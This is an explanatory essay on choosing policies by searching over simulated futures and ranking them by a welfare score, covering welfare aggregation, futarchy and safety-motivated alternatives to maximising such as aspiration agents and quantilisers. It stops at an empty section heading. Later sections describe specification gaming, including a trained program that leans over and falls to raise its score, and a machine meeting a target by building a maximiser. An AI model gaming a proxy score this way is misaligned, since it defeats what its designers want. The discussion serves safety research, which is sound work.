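# Choosing a future by computer search: can simulated worlds be ranked by a single welfare score?

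## How a search over possible futures works

A search over possible futures is a way of using a computer to decide what to do. A program proposes many courses of action, predicts how the world would develop under each, scores each predicted world by how well its people fare, and uses the scores to choose a course of action. Modellers have applied versions of the method to models of the whole world since the 1970s and to simulated economies since 2020. The method also appears in proposals for what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should do.

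The method has four parts. A generator supplies the policies to compare. A world model, which is a program or learned system, predicts what would follow from each policy. Each predicted course of the world is a candidate future, and a welfare score turns it into a single number by combining how well everyone in it fares. A selection rule then turns the scores into a choice. In the simplest version the four parts fit into one line:

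$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[W(f)\mid a\right]=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{f}P(f\mid a)\,W(f)$$

Here $a$ is a policy that a decision-maker could put into effect, and $A$ is the set of policies that the generator supplies. A candidate future is written $f$, and its welfare score is $W(f)$. $P(f\mid a)$ is the probability, according to the world model, that $f$ comes about under policy $a$. The expected welfare of a policy, written $\mathbb{E}$, is the sum of the futures' scores, each multiplied by its probability. The "arg max" selects the policy with the largest expected welfare, which is written $a^{*}$.

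### Proposing policies and predicting results

A generator rarely tries every option. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated economy in which a social planner sets the income tax. In economics, a social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who picks the policy that maximises a welfare score. This planner can set the rate in each of seven tax brackets anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of five points. That makes about 1.8 billion possible schedules for a single tax year, but the main phase of training covered only ten million tax years. The planner therefore learns by trial and error. It begins with nearly random schedules, observes how they affect welfare, and gradually shifts towards the kinds that did better.

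A language model can also propose the candidates. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) tests this in a family of games in which players can gain at the expense of the group. A language model writes a policy as a Python program, every player runs that program, and the model uses the results to write its next attempt.

A search cannot find anything that its generator omits. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), the policy research organisation RAND looked for present-day policies that would serve economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Its demonstration began with one instrument, a tax on pollution. Spending on education could not have ranked highest, because the underlying model did not include education.

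Unlike an ordinary forecast, the world model takes the policy as an input, so it can predict what would happen under different policies. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also requires that the model run forward over many steps, feeding each prediction into the next, and that its predictions inform a decision. For example, Drive-WM, a driving system covered in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), predicts a separate future for each of several manoeuvres so that a planner can compare them.

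An economy is harder to predict than a road junction, partly because people change their behaviour when the rules change. The Lucas critique is that data from an old policy therefore do not show how people would act under a new one. Zheng and colleagues respond by making the simulated people learn as well. Their agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins, each trying to do as well for itself as it can under the current tax. When the planner changes the tax, the agents adapt, and the planner then has to adapt to them.

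This deals with one gap, but the planner's ranking of taxes still holds only if people have no responses beyond those in the model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Agents in this economy have 50 possible actions, but they cannot emigrate or vote the planner out of office.

### What the score adds up

Most welfare scores start from a number for each person. Zheng and colleagues use a number that rises with the coins an agent holds, with each extra coin adding slightly less, and falls with the labour the agent has done. RAND instead used regional totals and averages. All four of its measures combined growth in output per head with growth in longevity, and two also included the state of the environment. Coins and longevity are measurable proxies for what people value, and errors in a proxy matter more the more strongly a search optimizes for it.

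If each person's welfare is a number, the simplest score for a world is the sum of those numbers. The average divides that sum by the number of people. The two scores always rank worlds with equal populations the same way, so their rankings can differ only when the population sizes differ. A third common score counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

Some scores fall between the sum and the worst-off rule. They give extra weight to people who are badly off, an idea philosophers call prioritarianism. Such a score applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, to each person's welfare and then adds up the results. A gain from 9 to 10 therefore counts for more than a gain from 24 to 25.

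Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, retell the case of a family with two children that can move to the city, where the children's welfare would be 20 and 10, or to the suburbs, where it would be 25 and 9. The second child is ill and needs treatment that only the city offers. The sum favours the suburbs, 34 to 30, and the worst-off rule favours the city, 10 to 9. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the badly off, could favour either. If the score adds up the square roots of the children's welfare, the suburbs still win, 8.0 to 7.6. If it adds up minus one divided by each child's welfare, which gives much more weight to the badly off, the city narrowly wins, −0.150 to −0.151. Somebody therefore has to decide how much extra weight to give the badly off before a prioritarian score can be calculated.

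Zheng and colleagues used two scores. They call one of them utilitarian, the usual name for the plain sum, but in their version each agent's welfare counts in inverse proportion to its income, which brings it closer to the prioritarian family. The other is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total of all incomes. Equality is

$$1-\frac{N}{N-1}\times\text{Gini}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality: add up the income differences over all ordered pairs of people, then divide by $2N$ times total income. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one person has everything. In an earlier paper from the same project, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned tax raised equality by 47 per cent over an economy without taxes and cut productivity by 11 per cent. The product counts that exchange as a gain of roughly 31 per cent.

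The choice of score can decide the outcome even when the facts are certain. Suppose world A has 10 people, each at welfare 8, world B has 30 people, each at 4, and world C has nine people at 12 and one at 1. The last column treats welfare as if it were income.

| World | Sum | Average | Worst-off | Sum of square roots | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 8 | 80 | 8 | **8** | 28.3 | 80 |
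| B: 30 people at 4 | **120** | 4 | 4 | **60.0** | **120** |
| C: nine at 12, one at 1 | 109 | **10.9** | 1 | 32.2 | 98 |

Each world comes first on at least one score. B has the highest sum because it has twenty more people than the others, although everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A. Whether extra people should raise a score is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) treat it as an extension of utilitarian principles. C has the highest average because nine people do very well and the tenth person's misery lowers it only a little. All five columns also depend on the assumption that an 8 for one person means the same as an 8 for another.

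The ranking of policies in simulated economies also depends on the welfare score. Zheng and colleagues compared a tax modelled on the United States federal schedule with one derived from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez tax always scored higher on their utilitarian measure, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity, especially with ten agents.

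*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a safe AI system with much the same parts. The system would learn a world model, infer a person's values from it, and search for the actions whose predicted results best satisfy those values. For simplicity, the proposal covers only one person, on the ground that combining many people's preferences is "not too hard". That looks optimistic, because the scores still rank the three worlds differently even though everyone's welfare is known exactly.

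The score must also combine earlier and later welfare. Zheng and colleagues reward their planner at each step with the change in welfare since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes would add up to welfare at the end of the run. But their discount factor is 0.998 per step, so an improvement at the last of the 1,000 steps counts for about 13.5 per cent as much as the same improvement at the first. RAND also discounts later gains. In a model that runs for a century or more, discounting can matter as much as the choice between the sum and the average.

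### Choosing a policy and choosing a future

The score ranks futures, but a government can only choose policies, such as passing a tax law or building a port. The outcome also depends on the weather, other governments, inventions and millions of private decisions, so each policy could lead to many possible futures, some more likely than others.

Suppose one policy is equally likely to lead to World A or World B, and a second is certain to lead to World C. On the sum, the first policy has an expected score of 100 (half of 80 plus half of 120), and the second scores 109. The second policy therefore ranks higher, even though B is the best future by that score and only the first policy can bring it about. If the world model's estimate of the chance of reaching B rose above 72.5 per cent, the first policy would rank higher, with the values of the three worlds unchanged.

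Part of the spread comes from chance within the model. Programmers handle this by running the same policy many times with different random numbers and averaging the scores, as in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*. A deterministic model gives only one future per policy, so it doesn't show this uncertainty. The rest of the spread comes from doubt about the model itself, which more runs of the same program don't reduce. RAND's model has 43 adjustable inputs, including the rate of economic growth and the level of pollution at which lasting damage begins. No one knows the right settings, so the researchers compare strategies across many guesses about how the world works. They call each combination of one guess and one strategy a scenario.

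Averaging over the spread requires a number for each future, and not every ethical rule supplies one. Adler and Norheim give the example of leximin, which refines the worst-off rule by settling ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on. Leximin can rank any two futures, but no numerical score can represent the ranking, so there is nothing to multiply by a probability. The sum and the prioritarian scores do supply a number, which helps explain why they appeal to people who want to run a search.

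Averaging over futures also requires their probabilities, and RAND doubts that anyone has credible ones for the coming century. It therefore looks for strategies that are "robust, rather than optimal", meaning that they do well enough across a wide range of futures and on several measures. It also favours adaptive strategies, which later decision-makers revise as they learn more. A policy in this sense is a rule for responding to events. The planner in the simulated economy follows one too, since it can reset the tax rates at the start of every tax year.

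### Three views of the procedure

A search can select the highest-scoring policy or accept any policy that scores above a threshold. It can also use a quantiliser, which draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of ordinary options, say the best 5 per cent.

Some people accept the formula as it stands. They argue that anyone who trusts the score and the probabilities has no reason to choose a policy they rate lower. Others would keep the search but drop the rule of choosing the top-scoring policy, because an error in the model or the score may have put that policy first. A third group would not choose a future this way under any selection rule. They doubt that a single number can settle what a society should become, or think the decision belongs to the people who will live with it.

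The disagreement is about whether one score can rank worlds with different people in them, whether a "best" world still ranks first after small changes to the model, and whether simulations show how real people would fare. It is also about what happens when a search selects strongly on a flawed score, and whether the search itself can do harm.

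## The case for picking the future with the highest welfare score

People who would choose the top-scoring policy argue first that somebody has to choose. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, argues that anyone who judges policies by their long-run results is already estimating those results, at least implicitly. A parliament that passes one budget and rejects another has in effect ranked two futures. If it had to write down the welfare score behind its ranking, other people could check the score and argue with it. Hanson gives a similar answer to the worry that people will game any official measure. Politicians already pursue one measure, votes, and people already game it.

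Hanson also says that consistent choices require combining everyone's values into one number. This is slightly too strong, because leximin is consistent but doesn't produce a number. A single score follows only if we also assume continuity, which is roughly the idea that any bad outcome is worth risking for a better one if the bad outcome is unlikely enough. Many people accept this when they risk a fatal crash to drive to the shops.

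### A criterion for models of the world

In the 1970s several groups published models of the world's population, food, industry and pollution. They typically described where current policies would lead, often to collapse, and then showed that the policies they recommended would lead to a better outcome. Snower (1980), in *Global Modeling and Target Optimality*, a working paper of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), complained that this comparison doesn't help a government choose among the many policies that might improve on the current ones. A government cannot adopt all of them. One group, for example, wanted each region to meet its basic needs from local resources, while another wanted a worldwide division of labour.

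Snower's remedy was to state a welfare score and look for the path that maximises it. He illustrated this with a very small world model, in which a fixed workforce either grows food or cleans up pollution. Growing more food adds to pollution twice over, because farming pollutes and because it takes workers away from the clean-up. Nature also breaks down some pollution by itself. Welfare at any moment rises with the flow of food, $F$, and falls with the stock of pollution, $S$. The planner's problem is

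$$\max_{F}\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,U(F,S)\,dt\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dS}{dt}=k(F,S)$$

Here $U$ is welfare at one moment and $r$ is the rate at which the planner discounts later welfare. The function $k$ gives how fast pollution builds up for a given amount of food and existing pollution. The calculation has to count both today's food and the future harm from the pollution it causes, since that pollution persists.

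Snower assumed that pollution is now rising and is already above its best long-run level. The optimal path then begins with an abrupt cut in food production and an abrupt increase in clean-up. Afterwards, food production partly recovers and clean-up declines. Clean-up is worth the largest sacrifice of food at the start because each extra unit of pollution does more harm when pollution is already high. The world ends up with less food and less pollution than it has today.

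A planner could reach the same end point by cutting food and expanding clean-up gradually, with no reversal, but this path scores lower than the one with the reversal. The gradual path is the scenario a person would naturally write by hand, and it may well beat current policy. According to Snower, none of the existing global models had considered such reversals.

The main argument for searching instead of comparing a few scenarios is that a computer can try far more policies than a person could, though still not all of them. People tend to propose policies that look sensible in outline, and there are far more possibilities than anyone could write down. An analyst who spent one minute on each tax schedule open to the planner in the AI Economist would need about 3,400 years.

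The model in Snower's example holds population, machinery and natural resources constant, and he accepted that a richer model might favour a steady path after all. Some global models were too large to optimise, and for those he suggested optimising a simplified copy, or "a model of a model". An optimum found this way could be a product of the simplification, but it still gives the modellers a candidate they had overlooked and can test in the full model.

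Stating the score also makes it easier to see what modellers disagree about. Suppose a second modeller minds pollution more than the first. Her optimal path has a deeper initial cut in food, a bigger jump in clean-up and a lower final level of pollution. If the two had published only their recommendations, nobody could have told whether they disagreed about values or about technology. When they publish their functions as well, readers can see that they use the same $k$ but a different $U$.

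### Why add up people's welfare?

Snower simply assumed a score for society as a whole. The best-known argument for building that score by addition is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns prospects, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has three premises:

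- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
- If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society.

The axioms require that a ranking cover every pair of prospects, contain no cycles, and satisfy continuity. They also require independence: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. Anyone who satisfies all four ranks prospects by expected utility, which is calculated in the same way as expected welfare. From these premises Harsanyi derived the formula that Mongin (1994) writes as

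$$u=\sum_i a_i u_i+b$$

where $u$ is society's utility, $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $a_i$ is the weight on that person, and $b$ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The premises so far allow negative weights. To make every weight positive, one adds that a prospect is better for society if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why addition comes out of premises that don't mention it. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A coin toss decides who gets what:

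| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Prospect 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both prospects Ann has a 50 per cent chance of an apple and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of a strawberry. The prospects are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the third premise they are equally good for society. Write $V$ for society's utility and set it at zero when both get coconuts. Because society also ranks by expected utility,

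$$\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, strawberry})=\tfrac12 V(\text{apple, coconut})+\tfrac12 V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people their fruit equals the value of giving Ann hers plus the value of giving Bob his. In each term on the right, only one person gets anything better than a coconut, so the term must equal that person's own utility multiplied by some weight, which makes the total a weighted sum of the two utilities.

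The same table shows why some critics reject the third premise. In Prospect 1 Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, while in Prospect 2 one of them always does better than the other. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer Prospect 1 even though neither Ann nor Bob has a reason to. Matthew Adler, one of the editors of *Prioritarianism in Practice*, is among those who reject the premise for this kind of reason. They accept it when outcomes are certain but not when there is risk.

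In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to choices made for a whole society. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and giving it to Ann would be exactly as good as giving it to Bob. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann outright. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Defenders can reply that "Ann wins a fair coin toss" and "Ann is handed the dose" are different outcomes, and that the score should value them differently. This reply preserves the axiom, but the world model must then record how people got what they have as well as what they have. Defenders also point out that a planner who prefers tossing seems to have the same reason to toss again after the coin has landed in Ann's favour.

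Amartya Sen objected to the theorem without disputing its premises. He pointed out that its utilities are numbers that represent rankings of risky prospects, and that they may not measure how well off people are. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the formula gives a higher score to two people at 5 (4.5) than to one at 10 and one at 0 (3.2), even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. The theorem is therefore compatible with prioritarian scores.

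One way to close this gap is to assume that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it offers more expected well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first, because it makes a sure amount of well-being no better than a coin toss that either doubles it or reduces it to zero. Another reply, from the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves, is that well-being may have no natural unit until we choose one. A box "twice the size" of another could have twice the height or twice the volume, and "twice as well off" may be similarly ambiguous. We could then define the unit by which risks are worth taking, so that utility and well-being match by definition.

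Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start with someone who already ranks risk-free outcomes by a utilitarian sum. They argue that if this ranking can be extended to risky prospects without breaking Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem's formula is a weighted version of the same sum.

Even if Sen's objection is left unanswered, the theorem narrows the choice of score. Anyone who accepts its premises has to reject the worst-off rule and the product of equality and productivity, because neither is a sum over people. The square-root score remains an option only if it also describes which risks are good for each person to take. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Weighting everyone equally, once their utilities are on the same scale, requires a further principle of impartiality, by which it doesn't matter who occupies which position. The argument also assumes a fixed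 set of people who agree on the probabilities.

### Futarchy: voters choose the score, markets predict it

In politics, people disagree about both how to score welfare and how likely each outcome is. Hanson's proposal, futarchy, separates the two disagreements. Elected representatives define national welfare, and betting markets predict which policies would raise it. In *Decision Markets Meta Policy*, Hanson suggests starting with a discounted sum of future gross domestic product. Legislators could later add leisure, happiness or artistic achievement, and an agency would measure the result after the fact.

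The markets use bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. Suppose the official welfare index runs from 0 to 100 and the proposal is to build a port. In one market, people trade a contract that will pay one dollar for each point on the index in ten years, provided the country builds the port. In a second market, they trade the same contract on the condition that it doesn't. Once the decision is known, one market is void and its traders get their money back. If the contracts trade at $62 with the port and $60 without it, the proposal becomes law.

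Hanson, in *Futarchy*, argues that markets forecast well because people who know little lose money and stop betting, while anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. Orange-juice futures have improved on official weather forecasts in Florida, and an internal market at Hewlett Packard beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales.

Futarchy's basic rule compares each proposal with not adopting it, a comparison Snower thought too weak, so it doesn't quite pick the best future. It can overcome this only through repetition, by continually testing new proposals against whatever is already in force. The welfare score it reaches depends on who gets to make proposals.

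### Do the prices measure what a policy would do?

A more basic objection is that the prices may measure the wrong thing. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight points out that the price of a conditional bet reflects what traders expect if a policy goes ahead, which can differ from what the policy would cause. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but also suspect that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. News that she had fired him would strengthen that suspicion, and she might go on to damage the company. The share price conditional on his dismissal could then be low even though the dismissal itself would help.

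A decision-maker needs to know the probability of a future if she imposes a policy, which statisticians write as $P(f\mid do(a))$. This is easy to get in a simulated economy, because the programmer can impose a tax and run the model. Markets and models that only learn patterns from past policies don't offer this control.

The problem can remain even when the market itself makes the decision. Dynomight's counterexample uses two coins and a market that flips whichever coin has the more expensive contracts, paying a dollar for heads. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A is the better choice, but a trader who expects somebody to find out which kind B is should pay more for B. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, the market will flip A, and the trader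 will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B far above A beforehand, although the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the problem lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. A contract on B is then worth about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the worse coin is flipped. Here B is only one percentage point less likely than A to land heads, but under the same rules its price would still be higher than A's if its chance of being the heads coin were as low as 43 per cent.

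Hanson accepts that these prices are misleading, but argues that this happens only when traders set prices, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. To avoid that sequence, he would let insiders trade, have the organisers announce the moment of decision just beforehand, and include "wait" as an option when the timing is uncertain. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that the market has approved, so that a rejection is weaker evidence about the state of the world.

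The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise without any new information from outside. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Suppose the welfare index will be 70 in a boom and 50 in a slump, each equally likely, and the statue would lower it by one point either way. If traders believe that such an extravagant project is approved mainly when other traders are confident, they might put the chance of a boom at 80 per cent given approval and 20 per cent given rejection. The contracts are then worth 65 with the statue and 54 without it, so the statue is built even though everyone knows it does harm.

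This depends on traders staying unsure about the economy until the end. If they can read each other's opinions from the prices as they trade, they should eventually learn little from approval. The essay grants that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed, but that is also when a market is least needed. Trading may also fail to correct the error because, once one option looks certain to lose, bets on it will almost certainly be refunded, so nobody earns much by fixing its price.

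Randomisation is of limited help. If a coin decided 5 per cent of all cases, the chance of a boom given approval of the bull would fall only from 80 to 78.5 per cent. The organisers could instead count bets only in cases that a coin decides, and cancel the rest. Traders would then have a reason to predict the effect of the policy itself, but manipulation would become cheap. Suppose a coin decides 1 per cent of cases and officials follow the higher price in 80 per cent of the others. A bad contractor that props up its own price wins the contract about 79 per cent of the time and risks its stake only 0.5 per cent of the time. It could stake almost 160 times the value of the contract and still break even.

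Hanson usually answers concerns about manipulation by arguing that it attracts better-informed traders, who profit by betting the other way. But here those traders would also get paid only 0.5 per cent of the time. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also cites a formal result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain types of decision market, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win.

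There is little evidence from practice. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether possible car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The essay on the bronze bull suggests that traders treated a decision to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But Ford later said that the markets had included features it never showed to customers, and that it may have unwound those bets instead of settling them at zero. That could explain the pattern just as well.

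Futarchy's current users are mostly cryptocurrency projects, where the score is usually the price of the project's own token. The bronze-bull essay allows that the method may suit them, because a token's value depends largely on confidence and a policy that signals confidence may really raise it. Even here, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that people have to screen the proposals, because a proposer can push up the price conditional on approval without creating matching value. According to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a handful of participants may also determine the values built into a market, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

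## The case for searching without maximising

An error in the world model or the welfare score can put the wrong policy first, so several proposals keep the search but don't automatically choose the top-scoring policy. They range from the mildest, in which people make the final trade-off, to the strictest, in which a computer may act only on plans that come with a mathematical proof.

### Showing people the trade-offs

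Suppose a government cares only about total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off person, but can't say how much of one it would give up for the other. Of the three worlds compared earlier, B beats C on both goals, with a total of 120 against 109 and a worst-off person at 4 against 1. The government can therefore drop C without choosing any weights. It still has to choose between A and B, because A has a lower total, 80, but its worst-off person is at 8. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of options for which any gain on one goal means a loss on another.

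A program can look for the front by repeatedly maximising a weighted sum of the goals with different weights, but this misses some options. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. The middle one is on the front, but if the weights add up to one, its weighted sum is always 4, while one of the others always gets at least 5. A more reliable method is to set a minimum for one goal, maximise the other, and then raise the minimum step by step.

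People then look at the whole curve and choose a point on it. Zheng and colleagues multiplied equality by productivity in their simulated economy, which settled how much of one was worth giving up for the other. With a curve, people could see how much productivity they would lose with each further step towards equality before committing to a formula. Researchers have drawn such curves for World3, a world model from the 1970s.

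A defender of the single score can reply that choosing a point sets the weights anyway. A government that picks A over B gives up 40 units of total welfare to raise the worst-off person by 4, so it values a unit of that person's welfare at least ten times as much as a unit of total welfare. This is true, but most people find it easier to judge a weight when they can see the outcomes it leads to.

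A more practical difficulty is that fronts grow quickly as people add goals. Adding average welfare as a third goal brings C back. If 1,000 policies scored independently and at random on every goal, about 7 of them would be on the front with two goals and about 76 with four. A front also doesn't protect anyone from errors in the model, because a policy is more likely to reach the front if the model overestimates what it would achieve.

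### Testing each policy in many models

RAND's study of the next hundred years, with its search for strategies that do well enough under many guesses about the world, is an example of robust decision-making. Robert Lempert, one of the study's authors, helped to develop the method. Here is a small invented case with four models:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Largest regret |
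|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 95 | 90 | 90 | 5 | **70** | 45 |
| Steady | 70 | 65 | 70 | 45 | 62.5 | **25** |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score any policy gets in the same model. Bold has the highest average score, and Cautious has the best worst case. Steady doesn't come first in any model, but its regret is never more than 25 points, which is why this method would favour it.

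The analyst next looks for what the failures have in common. Perhaps Model 4 is the one in which even low levels of pollution do lasting damage. The government could then adopt Bold with a rule for cutting back as soon as measurements show such damage, and the analyst would retest the amended policy in all four models.

The method also finds how probable a model must be to change which option has the higher expected score, without first assigning the model a probability. If the first three models are equally likely, Bold has a higher expected score than Steady unless the probability of Model 4 is above about 37 per cent. Critics argue that anyone who can judge whether 37 per cent is too high already has a probability in mind and could have maximised the expected score from the start, but judging that a probability is below 37 per cent takes much less knowledge than estimating it.

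The test's result depends on which models are included. If they all share a mistake, a policy can look robust and still fail. Lempert (2019), in *Bezos World or Levelers*, finds debates about AI policy similarly narrow because they mostly extrapolate current trends. He asks instead how AI might make fundamentally different worlds possible.

### Aiming for a target

A simpler alternative to maximising is to accept any policy that scores above a threshold, but this doesn't rule out the top-scoring policy. A computer programmed to reach a score of at least 60 may still push the score as high as possible if that is the surest way to reach 60.

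The research project SatisfIA therefore designs agents that aim for a particular value, or for a range with an upper as well as a lower limit. The project calls this goal an aspiration. The agent first works out the highest and lowest average results it could achieve from its present situation. If the target lies between them, it can always hit the target on average by mixing two actions. Suppose one action leads to an average result $L$ below the target $T$, and another leads to an average $H$ above it. The agent takes the second action with probability

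$$p=\frac{T-L}{H-L}$$

and the first one otherwise. After each step it adjusts the target to its new situation.

In one of the project's examples, an agent goes shopping for apples. The market sells them in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. If it takes the bus, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. Over many bus trips, it would average 2 apples if it always bought one pack and 4 if it always bought two. Suppose its target is an average of 3, halfway between the two. When the agent arrives in time, it can get either 3 or 6 apples, so it again aims for the halfway point, 4.5, by tossing a coin to choose between one pack and two. Since it arrives in time on only two-thirds of trips, its overall average is 3.

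The agent could also walk, which always gets it there in time, and buy one pack, so that it brings home exactly 3 apples every time. A maximising goal usually leaves only one policy, or a few that are equally good, but many policies can hit a target. SatisfIA's designers want to use this freedom for safety, for example by preferring policies whose results vary less or that change less of the agent's surroundings.

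They need such a preference because an average can be on target even when every possible outcome is terrible. An agent asked to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature could randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature is right. SatisfIA's algorithm is meant to mix moderate actions instead.

The project has proved that the basic method hits any achievable target, as long as the world model predicts correctly. So the design removes the pressure to push a flawed score upwards, but it still depends on the model. Oddly, an agent with a strict upper limit would also turn down a policy that made everyone better off than planned. One could defend this by treating a score far above the expected range as a likely sign of error, although sometimes the policy really will be that good.

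### Drawing from the best ordinary options

A quantiliser deals with suspicious scores by choosing partly at random. Jessica Taylor proposed it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The method starts from a distribution, $D$, which gives the probability of each option without a search. For example, $D$ might describe how likely human officials are to propose each policy. The quantiliser ranks these policies by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and draws one of them at random, weighted by its probability under $D$.

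Suppose each policy $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)$, meaning harm that the score overlooks, and suppose this cost is never negative. The quantiliser discards most policies and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. With $q=0.01$ it multiplies them by 100. No policy can gain more than that, so the probability $Q(a)$ that the quantiliser picks a given policy satisfies

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

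Multiplying both sides by the hidden cost and adding up over all policies gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be without the search. The limit is 10 times for $q=0.1$ and 100 times for $q=0.01$.

Suppose officials are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 policies, and the one with the highest score would cause a disaster. Choosing at random leads to the disaster one time in 1,000, while a maximiser always picks the disastrous policy. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ picks at random from the ten highest-scoring policies, so its risk is one in ten, 100 times the risk of choosing at random from all 1,000.

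The derivation doesn't depend on how the score goes wrong, so the bound holds even if the score puts the worst policies at the top. Some similar-looking rules, such as maximising the score minus a penalty for unusual policies, offer no such protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that the penalty rule still tends to settle on a single policy, which could do unlimited harm that the score misses.

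Quantilisers also deal with a well-known objection to thresholds, that a machine could meet its threshold by building a second machine that maximises. MIRI explains that a quantiliser will rarely do this if handing the decision to a maximiser is very unusual under the ordinary distribution.

### When the bound is useless

The bound limits the quantiliser's risk only relative to ordinary behaviour, so it gives little protection if ordinary behaviour is dangerous. If officials' usual proposals carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the bound for $q=0.01$ allows a chance of up to 1 in 100. If the usual chance is 1 in 100, the bound allows ruin to be certain.

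Repeated use also weakens the bound. If a government makes ten decisions in a row with $q=0.1$, each decision multiplies the bound by ten, so the factor for the whole sequence is ten billion. Applying the rule once to complete ten-step plans would keep the factor at 10, but the number of possible plans soon becomes too large to rank.

A less obvious weakness is the assumption that the score never leaves out anything good. If half of all ordinary policies have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100, the average hidden cost is zero, and 1/q times zero is still zero. But a quantiliser with $q=0.5$ could draw only from the harmful half, at an average cost of 100. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee.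 *When to use quantilization* places fully general tasks in this category, because actions in such tasks can have complicated effects far into the future. Choosing a policy for a whole society looks like one of these tasks.

Even where the bound holds, searching may not be worth the risk. If ordinary policies have an average hidden harm of 1, copying them limits the expected hidden harm to 1, while a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ raises the limit to 10. The top tenth of policies would have to outscore the average by more than 9 points for the quantiliser to offer a better guarantee.

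Carey tested the rule on three computer games in which the player's score was a poor proxy for what the designer wanted. Human players supplied the ordinary behaviour. In all three games, a program trained to maximise the proxy got a high score but did badly at the real task. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned forwards, so it leaned over and fell.

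The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's programs learned from samples of human play and could only approximate the rule, so the results don't contradict the mathematics. But they suggest that the guarantee is a poor guide to where the method will help in practice.

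It is also unclear what the ordinary distribution should be for choices about whole societies. A quantiliser choosing a national budget could sample from past budgets, but nobody has a sample of ordinary hundred-year plans. If the distribution comes from human proposals, the quantiliser will seldom find anything that people don't already propose. It would probably have missed Snower's abrupt cut in food production.

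### Acting only on plans with a proof

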